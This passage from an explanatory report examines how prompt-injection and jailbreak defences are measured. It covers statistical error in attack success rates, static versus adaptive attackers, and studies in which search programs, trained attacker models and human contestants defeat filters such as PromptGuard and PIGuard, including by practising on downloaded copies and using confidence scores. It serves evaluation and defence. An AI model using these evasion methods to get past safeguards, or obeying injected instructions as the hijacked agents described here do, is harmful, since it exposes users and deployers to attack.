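| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

Both columns are rates per attempt, and a whole multi-turn attack counts as one attempt. The scores of eight of the 15 models differed by more than 15 points between the two tests. GPT-5.4 did much better than Nova 2 Lite on the single-turn test but worse on the multi-turn test, so a buyer choosing between them by score would pick a different model depending on the test.

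Extra tries could account for some of the increases. If each turn of a conversation were an independent single prompt, about ten turns would raise the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 2.7% to 24.7%. But extra tries at the same goals can't lower a success rate, and attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded much less often in the multi-turn test. The two sets of attacks must therefore differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Conley and Chang present the results as comparative, not causal, and warn that they chose many prompts for their difficulty.

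Cisco sells AI security products, so it stands to gain from evidence that models fail under pressure, but it published its sample sizes and the contrary results. Because Cisco tested bare models, the results don't measure any module.

The two Grok rows come closest to a test with and without a safeguard, because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on reduced successful attacks by 30% in the single-turn test and by 51% in the multi-turn test, so a gain doesn't always shrink when attackers persist. A vendor with only single-turn results can't tell a buyer whether its module's gain would grow or shrink against multi-turn attacks.

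### How much could be luck

If all 100 attacks in a test fail, the vendor can report an ASR of zero, but the true rate may be higher. At a true rate of 3%, 100 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. The usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 3%. After $n$ attempts without a success, the limit is roughly $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 attempts. A true rate of 3% would be serious for a system open to repeated attacks, because at least one of another 100 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

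When there are some successes, the standard error describes how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew new attacks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for yes-or-no results from independent attempts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

where $A$ is the measured ASR. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. An ASR of 7% from 200 attempts has a margin of about 3.5 points each way. The approximation is poor when successes are very few, and at zero it gives a margin of zero, which is why that case needs the separate rule.

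For a difference between two systems, the standard errors combine:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_0^2+\text{SE}_1^2}$$

In the comparison of attack collections described earlier, attacks hijacked one retrained model on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and another on 11 of 40 (27.5%). The difference is 20 points with a standard error of 10.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 41 points. The model with the lower rate could be far more robust or no better. If these were the true rates, a test would need about 90 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

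Relative reductions can be less certain than they look. If successes fall from 20 in 200 attempts to 10 in 200, the vendor can advertise a 50% reduction, but the approximate 95% interval runs from a 4% increase to a 76% reduction. If they fall from 5 in 100 to 0 in 100, the vendor can advertise a 100% reduction, but even if the module did nothing, five successes would split 5 to 0 in one direction or the other about 6% of the time.

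### Comparing the same attacks

These intervals treat the two runs as if they used unrelated attacks. When the tester sends the same attacks to both systems, a paired comparison uses more of the information. An attack that succeeds on both systems, or fails on both, doesn't help to show which is better, so McNemar's test counts only the attacks with different outcomes. If the systems are equally robust, each of these attacks is as likely to favour one system as the other.

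The totals of 19 and 11 could come from very different sets of pairs:

| Lost by both models | Lost only by the first | Lost only by the second | Lost by neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 0 | 21 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 12 | 4 | 17 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 19 | 11 | 10 | 0.20 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the coin is fair. In the top row, all eight tasks with different outcomes favour the second model, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. In the bottom row, the 19–11 split could easily happen by luck. The published totals don't show which case applies, so a vendor needs to release the result of each attack with and without the module.

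Miller gives an equivalent adjustment to the standard error, where $r$ is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same items:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_0^2+\text{SE}_1^2-2r\,\text{SE}_0\,\text{SE}_1}$$

If the two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results makes the interval 29% narrower without any extra attempts. Results with and without a module will often be positively correlated, because an attack that fails against the bare model will usually fail against the protected one too. If the attacker writes different attacks for each system, the tester can still pair the results by goal.

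### Running the test again

Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the model's answers, but running each attack several times on both systems and comparing the averages reduces it.

Miller distinguishes between variation from the choice of test items and variation in a model's answers to the same item. More runs per item reduce only the second kind. If the items' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per item cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from having a limited number of items, and only new attacks can reduce it. Miller also advises against lowering the model's randomness just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test.

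Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, repeated four automated jailbreak attacks with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the ASR varied by up to 20 points across seeds, and in one case by 50. The test set had only ten requests, so one changed outcome moved the score by 10 points. The researchers recommend averaging results over at least three seeds.

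They also found that the ASR was 12 to 24 points lower when a jailbreak had to receive ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. They conclude that a single verdict overstates success, but requiring ten out of ten is very strict, because a response that a judge marks as harmful 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. The drop is better evidence of unstable verdicts than of overstated success. It disappeared when the researchers set the judge's randomness to zero, which is a sensible setting for a vendor's judge too.

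Repeated runs also make selective reporting possible. Suppose the baseline ASR is 10% and a vendor tests a module that has no effect five times, with 200 attempts each time. The lowest ASR of the five runs will average about 7.5%, which looks like a 25% reduction. The vendor should publish every run, or decide in advance which one counts.

### Clusters of similar attacks

All these formulas assume that each attack adds independent information, which rewordings of one attack don't. If each template has $m$ rewordings and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the suite is worth about as much as

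$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attacks. For 1,000 prompts made from 50 templates with 20 rewordings each and a correlation of 0.5, that is $1{,}000/10.5$, or about 95. An ASR of 10% then has a margin of about 6 points instead of the 1.9 that a count of 1,000 would suggest.

Writing 200 rewordings of each template would raise the total to 10,000 prompts but the effective number to only about 100. Using 100 templates with ten rewordings each would keep the total at 1,000 and raise the effective number to about 182. The tester has to estimate the correlation from the results, and it may well exceed 0.5 for a filter that recognises a template in any wording.

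Ordinary language-model tests have the same problem. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other research that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

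Cisco's margins may be too narrow because Conley and Chang calculate them as if all attacks were independent, but their multi-turn data contain nearly five attacks per conversation. GPT-5.4's multi-turn score has a margin of about 3.9 points if the attacks are independent and about 6.7 if those in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The 22-point rise is well outside even the wider margin, but many of the differences of one or two points between the lower-scoring models are within the margin either way.

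A tester can allow for clusters without estimating the correlation directly. For the invented suite, a program draws 50 templates at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the rewordings of each one and their results on both systems. It calculates the module's gain on this sample, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gains is an approximate confidence interval that accounts for both clustering and pairing. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, has tools for paired and clustered results, so a vendor that has kept its logs can do this with little extra work.

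## Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

When an attack fails, a more capable attacker looks at what went wrong and changes the attack instead of just repeating it. Most tests of AI defences leave this out and replay static attacks, which are written before the test and stay the same however the defence responds.

A static suite measures resistance to past attackers. Whoever wrote the attacks was trying to beat the models and filters of the time, and the module's developers have usually had a chance to study them since. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested an agent built on GPT-5 Mini, with no module, in 80 scenarios. A standard attack template from AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several of the claims discussed so far, never succeeded, so no module could have shown a gain in that test. Given up to 800 queries per scenario, a program that revised its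 injections after each failure succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

### What the attacker knows, sees and can spend

The claim "we tested against adaptive attacks" can describe very different tests. A reader needs to know what the attackers knew about the module, what they saw after each attempt, and how many attempts they could make.

Knowing how a defence works helped the attacker in a test of MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, something in the data must be prompting them, and MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B. Their program reached an ASR per goal of 76% without any information about the mechanism, and 95% once it had the published paper and the code. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works,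 a convention from nineteenth-century cryptography. This assumption is sensible for a commercial module because an attacker can often buy the product or read its documentation.

The feedback an attacker gets can be as little as whether the attack worked, or it can include the filter's confidence score, which is much more useful. If a filter is 99% sure that one message is an attack and only 80% sure about the next, it blocks both, but the attacker has learned which change helped. Nasr and colleagues found that a program's search for attacks becomes close to random when its only feedback is yes or no.

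Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, measured the effect of feedback separately from the effect of extra attempts. With the same number of queries, the same attacker model broke more of the test cases when it saw the result of each attempt before making the next than when it made each attempt independently. The difference was larger when the model had more queries.

Most comparisons of static and adaptive attacks lack this control. In the GPT-5 Mini test, the fixed template was a single text, while the adaptive program could make up to 800 queries, so some of the rise from 0% to 75% may come from the number of attempts alone.

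### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

The best-known evidence on adaptive attacks is still the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tried to break 12 published defences, for most of which the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

Three of the defences use prompting, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. MELON and Data Sentinel rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

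The researchers used four types of attacker. The first was a program that used information from inside the model to calculate which changes of wording would move it towards the forbidden answer. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for attempts that came closer to success. The third was a search program that kept a pool of promising attempts and had a language model rewrite them. The fourth was people. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to work best, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

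These attackers succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search program raised it to 96%. The ASR for two of the prompt-based defences rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every request tested.

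The results for the filters are the most relevant to a buyer, because the researchers also attacked the same agent without a filter. The agent here runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ASR is per goal, and the last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, leaving out goals that the program never reached:

| Filter | ASR, fixed template | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
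| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Only PIGuard was near-perfect against the static template attacks in this study. The other three filters already let through half or more of the template attacks that beat the bare agent, so the usual summary, that defences fell from near-perfect to near-useless, doesn't fit them. When attackers adapt, PIGuard's reduction in attack success relative to the bare agent falls from 100% to 29%, Protect AI's from 50% to 10%, and PromptGuard's from 13% to 6%. Model Armor's rises slightly, from 7% to 10%, but both figures are small.

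An adaptive test can also reveal a benefit that a static one misses. On GPT-5 Mini, where the template never worked, the search program reached 75% of the goals without a filter, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. These relative reductions of 25% and 35% are modest but appear real. PromptGuard made no difference. The figure was 81% with Protect AI, higher than with no filter, perhaps because the researchers left out some goals that this filter made unachievable, or because the search is partly random and ran only once on each scenario.

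Nasr and colleagues warn that their results aren't comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the 12 scores come from different benchmarks, and the attackers also differed. A vendor whose product scored 71% can't use the study to claim superiority over a product that scored 96% on another task. The four filters are easier to compare because they faced the same type of attacker on the same model and largely the same scenarios. However, the study was designed to test whether each filter would break, and ranking them would need repeated runs.

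### What people did with the same targets

The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence included, the organisers set one AgentDojo scenario as a challenge twice, once with the defence and once without. Contestants could watch the agent's actions as it responded but didn't know which defences might be running.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans because it pools the efforts of up to several hundred people on each scenario, while the program had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

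In the competition's PromptGuard challenge, the ASR per attempt was higher with the filter than without it for five of the six models. It rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.5% to 8.9% on Grok 4. A filter that only blocks messages can't make an agent easier to hijack, so the rise presumably reflects how contestants behaved. Shorter attacks earned more points, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it. If more contestants did that in the protected challenge, its ASR per attempt would go up. A competition like this is therefore good evidence that a module can be beaten, but its ASR per attempt is a poor measure of how much the module helps.

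### How far the results reach

Filters are still useful. Nasr and colleagues call detectors easy to deploy and useful for stopping "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", and many attackers are probably of that kind. Suppose a firm faces 1,000 copied template attacks and five determined attackers a year, and its agent behaves like the one in the table. Without a filter, about 300 of the template attacks would succeed, as would all five determined attackers. With PIGuard, none of the template attacks would succeed, but three or four of the determined attackers would. The filter would prevent almost all the incidents, although the remaining ones may well be the most serious.

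A module can also be worth having because it forces attackers to make more queries. With PIGuard, the median successful search took 46 queries instead of 13. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether defences could be broken and deliberately didn't limit their attackers' computing power, so they didn't count this as a benefit. In practice, every blocked attempt can trigger an alert. If a firm suspends an account after 20 alerts, the increase from 13 to 46 queries could determine whether an attack succeeds.

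The attacker may be able to practise elsewhere, though. Anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector and test messages against it in private, without alerting the customer. A private copy could also give the attacker the filter's verdict and confidence score, which the search program saw in the tests. This weakens the most common objection to adaptive tests, that they give the attacker unrealistic feedback. The objection is still fair to some extent, because a stranger emailing a company's assistant would normally see neither the verdict nor the score.

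Wallace and colleagues tried something similar on a vending machine in OpenAI's office, which an AI agent runs as a small business. Their attacker was GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product and offer it at that price, and cancel another customer's order. The case shows that feedback from a copy can be enough to attack the original, although an outsider might not be able to build such a close simulation.

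*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with an ASR per attempt between 0.5% and 8.5%. Contestants could read the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the organisers describe the results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That bound holds only for attackers no better than the contestants. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that when OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios for GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the human attackers in 13%.

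Another limit of the 2025 results is that they don't show that every kind of defence fails against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Injected text can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences work only for some tasks, though, because an assistant often has to read a message before it can know what to do.

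### PromptArmor's adaptive test

Some developers run adaptive tests of their own products, and the result depends on how good their attacker was. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that uses an ordinary language model to find injected instructions in incoming data and deletes them before the agent reads the rest. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the guardrail, it reduced the ASR per goal from 54.5% to zero against AgentDojo's static attacks.

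For the adaptive test, the developers used AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates and improves them according to how often they succeed and on how many tasks. They ran it once against the unprotected agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor. Each time they kept the five best templates, then tried both sets on both systems. A goal counts as lost if any of the five templates reached it:

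| Templates developed against | ASR without PromptArmor | ASR with PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.3% |

The adaptive attacker achieved an ASR of only 0.3% against PromptArmor, and Shi and colleagues conclude that PromptArmor withstands strong adaptive attacks. That conclusion calls for caution, because the templates developed against PromptArmor reached only 37% of the goals even with it switched off (left-hand column), about half as many as the other set. Adapting to PromptArmor seems to have made the attacker weaker in general without getting it past the module.

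PromptArmor may deserve credit for this. An injection subtle enough to escape the guardrail may also be too subtle to persuade the agent, in which case attackers have to trade persuasiveness for stealth. But the numbers would be the same if AgentVigil had simply searched poorly. It learns from successful attacks, so it has little to learn from when nearly every attempt fails. It also had no confidence score to guide it, and it was looking for templates that work across many tasks, which is harder than writing one injection for one situation. The description of the test omits the number of attempts.

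Nasr and colleagues list PromptArmor among defences whose developers tested them with general-purpose attack programs, without tailoring the programs to the defence. They didn't attack PromptArmor, so their study isn't evidence that it would break. The 0.3% is best taken as PromptArmor's score against AgentVigil. A sceptical buyer could ask for a test with a second attacker that sees the guardrail's verdicts and writes a separate injection for each goal.

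Running an attacker on the baseline, the system without the module, is a quick way to check its strength. The search program used by Nasr and colleagues reached every goal on two unprotected models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. If an attacker does poorly on the baseline when similar systems are known to be easy to attack, its results on the protected system don't prove much.

### Attacks built on the unprotected system

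Many vendors build their attack suite by attacking the unprotected model until they have enough successes, then replay those attacks with the module switched on. As the discussion of reruns showed, chance alone can lower the suite's success rate on the second run. Even if every attack worked every time on the unprotected model, the method would still favour the module, because the attackers never had to get past it.

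Suppose a tester has 100 goals and finds a working attack for each on the baseline. With the vendor's module on, 90 of the attacks fail, and the vendor advertises a 90% reduction. An attacker might rework those 90 attacks and get 50 of them through. The attacker would then achieve 60 of the 100 goals, and the reduction would be 40%.

Evidence from Dziemian and colleagues' competition suggests that this usually happens. After it ended, the analysts took attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them on the others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, took part in the analysis. Its report, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, says that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. In an extreme case, the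 organisers released 95 attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen but failed on every closed model in the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that contestants who found a trick on one model could adapt it for the next, so some of the attacks had in effect been developed on several models. That would exaggerate how readily attacks transfer, but it doesn't obviously explain why they transfer better in one direction. Wallace and colleagues also found a pattern compatible with this asymmetry when they replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training, which had included models up to GPT-5.5. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earliest GPT-5 models as on later ones.

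These comparisons are between models, but the same asymmetry follows logically for a filter that only blocks messages. An attack that beats the agent and filter together must have got past the filter and fooled the agent, so it would also work on the baseline, which is the agent alone, apart from randomness in the model's answers. But the filter may block an attack built on the baseline, so only some of those attacks carry over to the protected system.

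Replaying attacks built on the protected system against the unprotected one is also unfair, because it can make the baseline look stronger than it is. In the PromptArmor test, templates built on the protected agent succeeded on 37% of goals against the unprotected agent, while templates made for the unprotected agent succeeded on 70.5%. The attacker has to work on each system separately, as the section on fair tests explains.

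### Success as a curve

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, shows how an adaptive attacker's budget affects current models.

The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that work on the same goal in eight teams of two. Each agent may test 20 injections, for a total of 320 attempts. The agents start with strategies that worked on an older model. They can see the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. The suite contains 100 invented scenarios in which the injection has to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

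Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted the attacks in 87 of 100 scenarios through 150 attempts, but in only 66 through the full 320. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 13 broken scenarios after 150 attempts would imply about 26 after 320, and the actual number was 34. Luck could explain some of the gap with only 100 scenarios, but it is what one would expect from attackers who learn. The number of broken scenarios was still rising steeply when the attempts ran out, so resistance could fall below 66% with a larger budget.

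The choice of attacker matters as much as the budget. Suppose Google wanted to advertise how much more robust Gemini 4 Argon is than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study would support any of these claims:

| Attacker model | Attempts per goal | ASR per goal, 3.8 Flash | ASR per goal, 4 Argon | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66% | 13% | 80% |
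| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90% | 34% | 62% |

All three rows describe the same two models and the same 100 scenarios. A vendor that used last year's attacker and stopped at 150 attempts could truthfully report that no attack succeeded.

Kurakin and colleagues also varied whether the attacker could learn from one scenario to the next. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked starting with no strategies, 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could save each strategy that worked and reuse it in later scenarios, the figure fell to 5%. Real attackers keep notes, so a test that resets the attacker before every goal probably understates their success. The tester should at least state whether the attacker could reuse strategies across goals.

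These rates would overstate the danger to a normal user of Gemini. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model and chose harmless actions as goals, such as recording a set of health readings. They wanted to measure whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source, without its reluctance to do harm affecting the result. A model might carry out a harmless request and still refuse to leak a password. A smaller experiment used AgentDojo's malicious goals and kept all of Google's outside protections on. In that experiment, a version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. The attacker model and budget also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the protections contributed.

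To evaluate a module, a tester would plot attack success rate against number of attempts, with one curve for the baseline and one for the protected system. At the number of attempts the threat model allows the attacker, the vertical gap between the curves is the security gain. The horizontal gap is how many more attempts the attacker needs to reach the same success rate. If the curves meet at 200 attempts, the module only delays the attacker, and whether the delay is worth paying for depends on whether anyone is watching the alerts.

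### GPT-Red and the attacker that trained the defence

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol has "6x fewer failures" on the company's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark than its best production model from four months earlier. (In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions.) The improvement comes from training rather than a separate module, but the claim has the same form as a module vendor's. Six times fewer failures is a relative reduction of 83%. OpenAI didn't name the older model or give its failure rate in the announcement, so the rate could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

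Much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker earns rewards for successful attacks and defender models earn rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

It would be surprising if that number were high, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned patterns specific to this one attacker. GPT-Red was not trained against GPT-5.6, since its own training finished first and used models only up to GPT-5.5. It can query the new model and revise its attacks, so the test is adaptive in the usual sense, but the defence has the advantage of having been trained after the attacker and on its attacks. A vendor has the same advantage when it tunes a filter with its own attack tool and then publishes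 the filter's score against that tool.

Wallace and colleagues took several steps to reduce this problem. They sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all agentic coding, out of the training. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. That is far below 99.95%, but still a considerable achievement, given that the attacks were selected for strength and that label errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests. The held-out tests also differ in using indirect injections, which are hidden in data that the model reads, so distance from the training material may not explain the whole gap.

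In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked successive models in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition that it had not trained on. Fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, even though OpenAI's protections outside the model were off, which made attacks easier. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the remaining success rate for stronger injections at about 3.8% and notes that an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts would still succeed many times.

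The new scenarios test whether GPT-5.6 can apply what it learned in unfamiliar settings, but the attacker is still GPT-Red. To test the model against attackers who had no part in its training, Wallace and colleagues used the human attacks from the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after one grading error was corrected. But a perfect score here is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these are static attacks that people wrote in 2025 to beat older models.

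The missing test would let a capable attacker that contributed nothing to GPT-5.6's training adapt to the model. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger versions of GPT-Red. If the next version trains against GPT-5.6, its success rate before OpenAI retrains GPT-5.6 would be much better evidence than the 0.05%.

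## False alarms, lost work and severity

A module that blocks every message has an ASR of zero, even against the most capable adaptive attacker, but it makes the assistant useless. A real filter can come fairly close to this, and the ASR alone won't show it.

Three other measures show how much the module interferes with legitimate work. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the module blocks or flags. Benign utility is the share of tasks the system completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when the data it reads contains an injection.

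A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high benign utility, because an agent may read many inputs in one task. If an agent opens 20 documents per task and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 18% of tasks. The agent will still complete only some of the interrupted tasks, so a tester has to measure task completion directly.

### Work lost during an attack

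When a model refuses a jailbreak, no honest user loses anything, because the attacker made the request. In a prompt injection, the user has made a legitimate request and still needs an answer, so an agent that avoids the attack by stopping work still fails the user.

He et al. measured both outcomes on the small model Qwen3-4B. The table shows results for ChatInject, the static attack that imitates chat formatting, on 420 tasks. Benign utility was measured on 97 tasks without attacks.

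| Defence | ASR per attempt | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 32% | 62% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 34% | 58% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58% | 65% |

CaMeL is one of the defences mentioned earlier that plan the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted data. PIPETTE here means the complete system, which uses its attack tool to find attacks and then retrains the agent on them.

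PromptGuard has the lowest ASR but also completes the least work under attack. Testing only on clean tasks would not have revealed this, because PromptGuard completes two more of them than the undefended agent. The loss occurs when the filter detects something and discards the whole input, including the information the user needed. Someone who only wants to disrupt the agent can therefore stop its work by planting text that triggers the filter.

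The comparison with the undefended agent is complicated because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, a search program hijacked the undefended agent in 28 of 40 cases, and the agent completed the user's task in 39 of 40, so it must have done both in at least 27. Because of this possible overlap, the undefended agent in the ChatInject test could have safely completed anywhere from none to 32% of its tasks, and it isn't clear whether PromptGuard reduced that share. The overlap doesn't change the ranking of the three defences, because their ASRs are too low. During an attack, the agent earns one of PIPETTE's training rewards only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. A vendor could report the share of runs that meet both conditions.

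He and colleagues designed the PIPETTE defence, and a fixed attack on a small model is a limited test of it. On Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE reduced the search program's attack success rate per goal from 70% to 5%, but utility under attack also fell, from 97.5% to 90%. The added protection is probably worth the lost utility.

Retraining can also reduce utility by much more than that. In the earlier comparison of attack collections, attackers succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on 6 of 40 tasks after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, and on 10 after reinforcement learning. But the model's benign utility, originally 40%, fell to 15% after supervised fine-tuning and 30% after reinforcement learning. A model that rarely completes tasks is also less likely to complete an attacker's, so part of the apparent security gain may be a loss of ability.

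### Choosing a threshold

Most filters give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages.

Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* reports both detection rates and false alarms for the company's own filter. The filter catches about 95 of every 100 attacks when false alarms are capped at 1 in 100 harmless messages, and nearly 99 when the cap is raised to 4 in 100. The looser cap cuts missed attacks by almost 80% without any improvement in the product. A vendor that published only detection rates could pick whichever setting beat its competitors.

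Testers can prevent this by adjusting every filter to the same false positive rate before comparing detection rates. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set several detectors to flag 5% of 200 ordinary prompts. They then attacked HiddenDetect, a detector that monitors a model's internal activity, with jailbreaks optimised to evade it. Their figures imply that it caught about 4% of the attacks on Llama 2 and almost none on another model, Vicuna. The shared false positive rate makes this failure easy to interpret, because a detector that flagged messages at random would have caught 5%. The test was severe, though, since the researchers were promoting a rival detector and gave the attacker full access to the model.

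A sample of 200 harmless prompts is rather small for setting a threshold. If 10 of them exceed it, the false positive rate on further prompts of the same kind could easily be 3% or 8%.

The false positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless messages tested, just as the ASR depends on the mix of attacks in the suite. Zhang and colleagues describe harmless requests that look suspicious because of their vocabulary, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that guardrails commonly mistook requests for code review for attacks. Two filters with the same false positive rate on general questions could therefore have very different rates at a software company, so the buyer's own traffic is the best sample.

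### GuardionAI's leaderboard

Vendors can also hide the trade-off by combining detection and false alarms into one score. *Agent Security Benchmark*, a page from the security company GuardionAI, ranks guardrails by F1 score and tells readers that a higher score means stronger protection. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate (also called recall) and precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are really attacks. GuardionAI sells the product in first place. Its detailed results are:

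| Guardrail | F1 score | Precision | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 86.3% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 43.0% | 93.5% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 18.7% | 76.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 96.3% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

ModernGuard detects three times as many attacks as Prompt Shield but flags nearly seven times as many harmless messages. With 10,000 harmless messages a day, ModernGuard would raise about 1,630 false alarms and Prompt Shield about 240. Many companies would consider 1,630 false alarms a day unworkable.

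The published rates imply that about 58% of the test messages were attacks. A filter that flagged every message would therefore have a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 58% and an F1 score of about 73%, which would put it second on this leaderboard, well ahead of Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

The ranking also depends on the share of messages that are attacks. If only 1% were attacks and the filters' detection and false positive rates stayed the same, Prompt Shield's F1 score would be 15% and ModernGuard's 9%. GuardionAI chose a test with a high share of attacks, which favours a filter that flags messages readily.

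ModernGuard may still be the better detector. GuardionAI ran the products at medium to medium-high sensitivity, so their false positive rates weren't matched. If Prompt Shield also flagged a random 14% of the messages it let through, its false positive rate would rise to 16.3%, the same as ModernGuard's, but its detection rate would reach only 38%. Lowering Prompt Shield's threshold should work better than flagging at random, but only a new test could show whether it would raise detection to ModernGuard's 84.6%.

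A second page, the model card for GuardionAI's *ModernGuard-1*, gives the older filter's false positive rate as 11.2% instead of 16.3%. It also repeats the 88.1% and 84.6% under the headings "English" and "Multilingual". Their harmonic mean is exactly the reported F1 score, so precision and detection rate are almost certainly the right labels. GuardionAI claims a false positive rate of 1.8% for ModernGuard-1, the newer filter, but warns that the rate may be higher in fields such as cybersecurity research. Without the raw counts, a buyer can't check any of these rates.

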